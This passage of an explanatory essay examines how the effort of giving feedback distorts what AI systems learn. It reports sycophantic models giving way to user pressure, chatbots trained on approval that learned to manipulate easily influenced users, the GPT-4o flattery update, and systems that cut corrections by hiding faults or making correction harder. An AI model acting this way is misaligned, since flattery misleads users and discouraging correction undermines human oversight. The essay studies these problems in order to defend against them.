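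*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 45 studies and found that people who built an object valued it more than people who didn't, by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. Studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the average to 0.38. With a difference of 0.38, about 65 percent of builders would value the object more than the average non-builder does.

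It is less clear that effort is the cause. Pelled found that people valued what they built more in studies where building gave them a stronger sense of ownership, and suggests that effort may matter mainly because it makes people feel that a thing is theirs. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) also supports the ownership explanation, while *Competence and the IKEA Effect* attributes the higher value to feelings of competence. In some of Pelled's studies, people "made" an object by pressing a button on a 3D printer. The effect in those studies was 0.34, compared with 0.61 in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. If ownership is the cause, a single click that makes a text feel like their own could lead people to value it more, and more effort would not necessarily increase that value further.

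The bound from a first correction still holds. Ben decided to cross the room before he had made any effort, so the carpet was already worth the walk to him. But the effort may have changed anything an observer measures afterwards. If Ben now says the carpet is worth ten minutes to him, he may be right, but it might have been worth only eight before he got up.

### Carrying on because of what is already spent

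People may also persist because of effort they cannot get back, known as a sunk cost, even if they don't value the result any more. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* revisits a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, in which 240 students made imaginary financial decisions for a company. The students were more committed to an earlier decision that had turned out badly if they were personally responsible for it. Someone who chose a chatbot for the whole office might likewise keep correcting it long after a colleague would have given up.

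Suppose another one-minute attempt is worth only half a minute to Ben, so he should stop. If each minute spent on failed attempts adds a tenth of a minute to his willingness to continue, he will try again after six minutes anyway. An observer who applied the threshold model would infer a gain at least twice as large as the real one.

### Telling the causes apart

When someone stops giving feedback, different changes should bring it back:

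| Why the person stopped | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Give them a break | Corrections return |
| Lost hope | Show them that a correction worked | Corrections return without a break |
| The system improved | Secretly restore the old version | Corrections return at once |

A break may also let people calm down or forget how badly the last session went, so if they start correcting again after a break, that doesn't prove they were tired. Varying the order at random, as Jeong and colleagues did, is more reliable. A designer could plant the same fault early in the session for some people and late for others. Suppose 90 percent correct it in the first ten minutes and 50 percent after two hours. If their hopes have not changed, the noisy model implies that the cost of a correction has risen by about 1.3 times the typical error in people's judgements. By repeating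 this at several points in the session, the designer could measure how the cost rises and use those figures instead of a fixed cost.

Without such measurements, the designer has to guess. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) models fatigue by lowering each annotator's performance in steps over the working day, but the 2 percent steps in its example are assumptions. A better estimate requires logs of how long a person has been working and when they last rested. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour.

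Silence after many corrections is best treated as missing data. After fifteen corrections, Ada's cost of giving feedback reaches 4, and at that cost her silence is hardly evidence of how much she cares, as in the earlier example with two possible strengths. The views of people who keep giving feedback are a poor substitute for hers, as in the care home. How she responded to the same fault before she was tired is a better guide.

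To find out whether effort creates attachment, a designer has to separate the effect of doing the work from the willingness to do it. Suppose a robot asks many people whether they would spend five minutes correcting it, then excuses a random half of those who agree. Later, everyone states how many minutes of their time a dry carpet is worth. The average is 3 among those who refused, 10 among those who agreed but were excused, and 12 among those who did the work. The work therefore added two minutes, and the difference between 3 and 10 existed before anyone did it. The excuse has to be a surprise, because people who expect to be excused will agree to work they would otherwise refuse.

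## Manipulation by users and by the system

Tiredness, habit and attachment can distort Ben's corrections even when he isn't trying to mislead anyone. But he may also exaggerate on purpose, for example by shoving the robot's arm with both hands, which gives anyone who disagrees with him a reason to exaggerate too.

### A contest of effort

Suppose Ada wants the robot to go around the carpet and Ben wants it to take the short way across. Getting their way on every trip is worth 20 minutes a day to each of them. The robot divides its trips in proportion to the time each person spends giving feedback, so if Ada spends *a* minutes a day and Ben spends *b*, Ben gets *b* / (*a* + *b*) of the trips.

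Ada and Ben begin by spending one minute a day each, and each gets half of the robot's trips. If Ada spends a minutes, Ben's best reply is √(20a) − a minutes. When she spends one minute, his best reply is 3.5 minutes, which would win him 78 percent of the trips. Ada's best reply to that is 4.9 minutes, and Ben's best reply to hers is 5. At five minutes each, neither can gain by changing, and the robot again divides its trips equally. Together they now spend ten minutes a day, up from two, to get the same division.

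This gets worse as the robot gives more weight to effort. If it squared each person's minutes before comparing them, each would spend ten minutes a day, which is as much as half of the trips is worth to them.

The contest still carries some information. If the short way were worth only 10 minutes to Ben, he would end up spending 2.2 minutes and Ada 4.4, so she would make twice the effort for a preference twice as strong. But an observer who compared these figures with the original one minute each would conclude that both had come to care more, when they had only learned how the robot works.

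People seem to adapt to systems that learn from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labelers who choose between options as if they had different preferences. They prove that a single dishonest labeler can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the labeler disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

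### Language models that give way

Ben could also get his way by repeating himself, if the system gives in to persistence. Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model drops a correct answer, or endorses a user's opinion, because the user pushes back.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question, and then a scripted user pushed one answer three times, more directly each time. When a question had a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. The test used 200 questions and 13 styles of pressure, and two other models judged the replies. The table leaves out conversations in which the model agreed with the user's answer before any pressure.

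| What the user pushed | Model endorsed it at the end |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, which one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, which takes four or more clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody knows | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Persistence works best where the model can't check the claim. On the harder puzzles, models gave way in 35.5 percent of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5 percent when they could. When Yang and colleagues gave two of the models as much time to reason as possible, neither gave way on any puzzle. Reasoning helped less with personal choices, where one model's endorsements fell from 44 to 25 percent and the other's stayed at about 90 percent.

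Emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition. Repetition succeeded in 15.0 percent of conversations, emotional appeals in 13.2 percent and fallacious arguments in 12.9 percent. Of the final concessions, 84 percent first appeared after one push and only 6.6 percent after the third, so a user who gets their way on the fifth complaint may have needed only the first.

Persistence may have worked better on older models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that three older open models gave way more often to an opinion repeated over several rounds than to one stated once.

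A model is sometimes right to give way, because the user may be correct. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with the same doubtful remark. One model initially answered about 66 of every 100 questions correctly. After the challenge, it abandoned about 9 of those right answers but corrected about 15 of the 34 wrong ones, so it got more right overall. The gain disappeared when the model had room for only a few sentences of reply. *Not One Belief* (2026), however, found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers without fixing wrong ones.

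Lee also tried to suppress the habit by altering the model's internal activity. In a test without reasoning, the strongest setting reduced how often the model abandoned right answers from 6.1 percent to zero, but it also reduced how often the model corrected wrong ones from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Training a chatbot to ignore persistent users might likewise make it ignore users who have found a real error.

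### When software makes the effort

All these scripted users persisted without caring about anything. Anyone can now do the same by having a chatbot write a complaint and a hundred follow-ups.

If Ben spends 30 minutes writing a complaint with a one-in-ten chance of success, then success is worth more than 300 minutes to him. If software cuts the work to one minute, that lower bound falls to ten minutes.

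Software also changes the contest over the carpet. If the trips are again worth 20 minutes to both Ada and Ben, but Ben's software produces ten minutes of apparent effort for each minute he spends, each of them spends about 1.7 minutes. The robot records 16.5 minutes from Ben, though, and gives him 91 percent of the trips. If Ada gets the same software, each of them again spends five minutes and gets half of the trips, but the robot records 50 minutes from each.

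The best evidence that writing becomes a weaker signal when it takes little effort comes from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each written proposal fitted the job, and measured effort as the time between opening the advertisement and applying. Before ChatGPT appeared, applicants took about a minute and a half on average.

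In the earlier data, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote one that fit the job better. A proposal one standard deviation better than average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $25.67 less. In the 2024 data, the figure was $14.85. Scores were also more spread out by then, so the value of each extra point fell even more sharply, from about $9 to about $3. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher.

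Other things also changed between the two periods (applications per job doubled, for example), so Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got 19 percent fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14 percent more. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that after the AI tool arrived on the same website, the correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, and employers began relying more on work histories. A company that can no longer learn much from long complaints might similarly turn to a user's record, such as how often their earlier complaints proved justified.

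Public bodies may be facing the same problem. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in demand. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Some letters in German social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. People there contest refusals more often now that it is easy, but there is no evidence that they have become more likely to win.

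The 84 cases can't show how much of the rise AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. AI's contribution to the rise in complaints in Britain is also uncertain. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to the Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50 percent above the 2024 level, but a new law on renters' rights had also made people more willing to complain. *Generative complaints* (Rosenbaum) found a broad rise across a dozen British complaints bodies, none of which seemed to have formally analysed AI's role.

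Some of the new complainants probably had good cases all along, like the patients who never appealed their insurers' decisions. Now that complaining takes less work, silence is better evidence that people are satisfied, at least among those who know how to use the software.

A dispute in California shows what can happen when officials treat the number of comments as a measure of how strongly people feel. In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region considered fees on new gas heaters. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint from the *Los Angeles Times*, the agency received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for advocacy. It usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an item. Its board rejected the proposal seven to five.

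Planning Magazine reports that staff contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not written. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false, and the agency never established that AI wrote them. The vote may also have had other causes, since almost 40 local governments opposed the rule and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. About 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, which was better evidence of strong feeling than an email that took at most one click.

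The charity mySociety, which runs websites for contacting public bodies, expects this kind of signal to get steadily worse. Its *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns against using volume as a proxy for how strongly people feel, especially in disputes such as planning decisions, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Automated objections may also be more persuasive to other machines. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers gave models probability exercises along with wrong suggestions. The suggestions misled the models by far the most when they came with a justification that another model had written in earnest.

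### Fewer corrections without fewer faults

The system can distort the signal too. Gao and colleagues' writing assistant aims to minimise edits, and a company might reward a robot for needing few interventions. Either system could score well by doing better work, but also by making corrections harder, less likely to work or less obviously necessary.

Suppose a robot commits one fault against each of 100 users. Fixing the fault is worth between 0 and 10 minutes of a user's time, spread evenly across the users. A correction takes two minutes and works half the time, so it is worthwhile only for users who value the fix at more than 2/0.5, or four, minutes. The 60 users above this threshold each make one correction. The last column adds the time users spend on corrections to the value of fixing the faults that remain.

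| What the robot does | Users who correct it | Total loss to users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 410 minutes |
| Commits half as many faults | 30 | 205 |
| Hides half of its faults | 30 | 455 |
| Doubles the time a correction takes | 20 | 490 |
| Halves the chance that a correction works | 20 | 495 |

Doubling the time a correction takes raises the threshold from four minutes to eight, so 40 people stop giving corrections even though what they want hasn't changed. A company that counted corrections would prefer either of the last two rows to the one where the robot became twice as good, although those two are the worst for users. If it also still assumed that a correction took two minutes, it would wrongly conclude that those 40 people each valued a fix at less than four minutes.

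This can happen without anyone planning it. If the system can affect how hard it is to correct, a training program that rewards a low count will favour whatever lowers that count, including making correction harder. A robot arm that learned to hold its path more stiffly would get smaller pushes, as the earlier calculation with a spring showed, and one that learned to move faster would leave people less time to reach it.

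Making feedback easier or harder to give has large effects on how often people speak up. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 33 percent rise in reports after Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, though the number of problems in the city probably didn't rise that much. Companies have also used this effect to discourage customers from leaving. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of making people who wanted to cancel its Prime subscription go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle this and other complaints about Prime. Subscribers who gave up partway through cancelling would have been counted in the company's figures alongside those who wanted to stay.

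A chatbot can also leave people unsure whether their correction worked. One model in Lee's experiment opened 80 percent of its replies to a challenge by conceding or apologising, but abandoned only about 20 percent of its right answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models responding to false claims often bury their disagreement in agreeable phrases, in all five languages it examined. A user who reads "you're right" may stop objecting even though the model's answer hasn't changed.

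### Training on approval

Approval is easier to raise than quality, because people tend to like being agreed with. Yang and colleagues trace the history of this finding. Research published in 2024 linked sycophancy to the comparisons developers use for training, in which people often prefer answers that agree with their own views. Theoretical work from 2026 shows that training amplifies this agreement whenever the learned reward is higher for agreeing with people than for correcting them.

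In a 2024 experiment, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate easily influenced users, even when such users made up only 2 percent of the total, and behaved normally with most of the others. Someone looking only at the average rating across all users could easily have missed the manipulation.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It later said it had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. The update combined several changes, so the clicks may not have been the only cause. Some of OpenAI's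 own testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to good test scores and to a trial in which users seemed to like the model.

Flattery also leaves users with no reason to correct the model. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a loop in which a sycophantic model confirms what a user already believes, so the user never sees the evidence that would prompt an objection. In the table above, this would count as hiding faults. It is harder to detect than a slow menu because these users don't complain and would say they were satisfied if asked.

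### When the interface changes the answer

Even a well-meant interface affects what people express. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a simple driving game in which players lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Everyone learned the same scoring, so the researchers knew what people were supposed to want and could hold it fixed. They then asked people to compare pairs of short drives.

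There are two sensible ways to do this. One is to add up the points earned during the clip, and the other is to ask how good the driver's decisions were. A car that picks up a coin while heading away from its destination does well by the first standard and badly by the second. The researchers tried three ways of steering people toward one standard or the other:

| Change | People per group | Effect on the answers |
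|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score by that standard | 39 to 43 | Clear shift toward either standard |
| Teaching people to use the standard | 10 | Clear shift toward either standard |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small shift, significant only for points earned |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or good decisions. In a later version of the game that involved chance, a third question moved people significantly toward a standard it was not meant to promote. The groups were small, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a designer can evidently change the answers unintentionally.

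Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard their changes as clarification. A learning program is built on an assumption about the standard people judge by, and it learns more accurately when that assumption is correct. Most of the changes led to better reward functions, measured against the known scoring, but teaching people to add up points made the result worse in one experiment.

Outside a game, there is usually no known scoring to check against. Suppose the mop robot asks Ada, "Is the carpet still usable?" instead of "Did I go the way you wanted?" She could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If the company chose the first question because it produces fewer complaints, most people would call that manipulation, even though Ada understood the question and answered it honestly.

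A reasonable test is whether people would stand by their answers after learning why the designer framed the question that way and what the system will do with the answers. Ada would probably withdraw her yes if she knew it would send the robot back over the carpet. Someone who learned to judge drivers by their decisions might well keep the new standard. The test can't settle every case, since people may also defend an answer because they have already given it.

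### Limiting the reward for effort

One defence against exaggeration is to cap how much effort counts. The table uses the earlier version of the contest in which the trips are worth 20 minutes to Ada and 10 to Ben.

| Most minutes that count | Ada spends | Ben spends | Ada's share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.4 | 2.2 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A cap of one minute cuts the total effort from 6.7 minutes to 2, but the robot can no longer tell that Ada cares more. The designer has to choose between reducing wasted effort and learning more about how much each user cares.

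Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a training method never gives any labeler a reason to lie, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit for k labelers. Their own method avoids this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour separately. It estimates how much each labeler values each feature and takes the median. If five people's weights on keeping the carpet dry are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the median and the average are both 4. If the last person falsely reports a weight of 60, the average rises to 14.8 but the median stays at 4. It would also stay at 4 if that person's weight really were 60.

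Both defences depend on counting people, so they fail if one person can pose as many people. Schmitz and colleagues recommend official digital identities for the most exposed public services, partly because services can then limit how often each person applies. Services can also use these identities to fill in known details automatically, which saves honest applicants some work.

### Keeping the cost out of the system's hands

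The designer can prevent the system from discouraging corrections by making sure it can't change how much effort they take. A stop button wired separately from the robot's software takes the same effort to press whatever the robot has learned. For a chatbot, a different team could run the complaint form, and the company could leave the number of complaints out of the training reward.

Keeping the effort of giving feedback constant is not enough if the system can still affect whether people think a correction will work. A robot that says "understood" and carries on as before makes people less hopeful that corrections will work, even if the correction button is just as easy to press. An independent record of what changed after each correction would help, especially if users could see it.

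An auditor can also compare the corrections people volunteer with the answers they give when asked. In the example with 100 users, if the robot halves its faults, it gets half as many corrections, and half as many people report a fault when asked. If it instead doubles the time a correction takes, corrections fall by two thirds, but everyone still reports a fault when asked. If a gap opens between the two figures, the auditor has good reason to investigate.

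Such an audit would miss faults that people hadn't noticed and flattery they enjoyed, so the auditor also needs to inspect some of the work directly or plant known faults. The wording of the questions should stay the same from one audit to the next, and the company whose system is under review should not choose it.

The simplest protection for users is an easy way to object, such as a single tap that anyone can reach. Ada and Ben could then each tell the robot which way they want it to go, whatever their health or spare time. A tap would reveal almost nothing about how strongly they care, but the designer could measure that with something scarce, such as the monthly priority flags described earlier. People could also automate these taps, so a public version would need a limit per person.

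In 14 of Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases, governments responded by making it harder for people to reach them. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. These measures are quick and tend to work, but they most hinder people who are poor or less used to computers.

mySociety suggests deciding openly what should count instead. Britain's information regulator, for example, gives priority to complaints with the most public benefit. The British Academy scores applications and then chooses partly at random among those above a cutoff, so applicants gain less from polishing one that is already good enough. A company with more complaints than it can investigate could do the same, checking that each describes a real fault and then drawing lots, which would give a user no reason to have software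 write a longer one.
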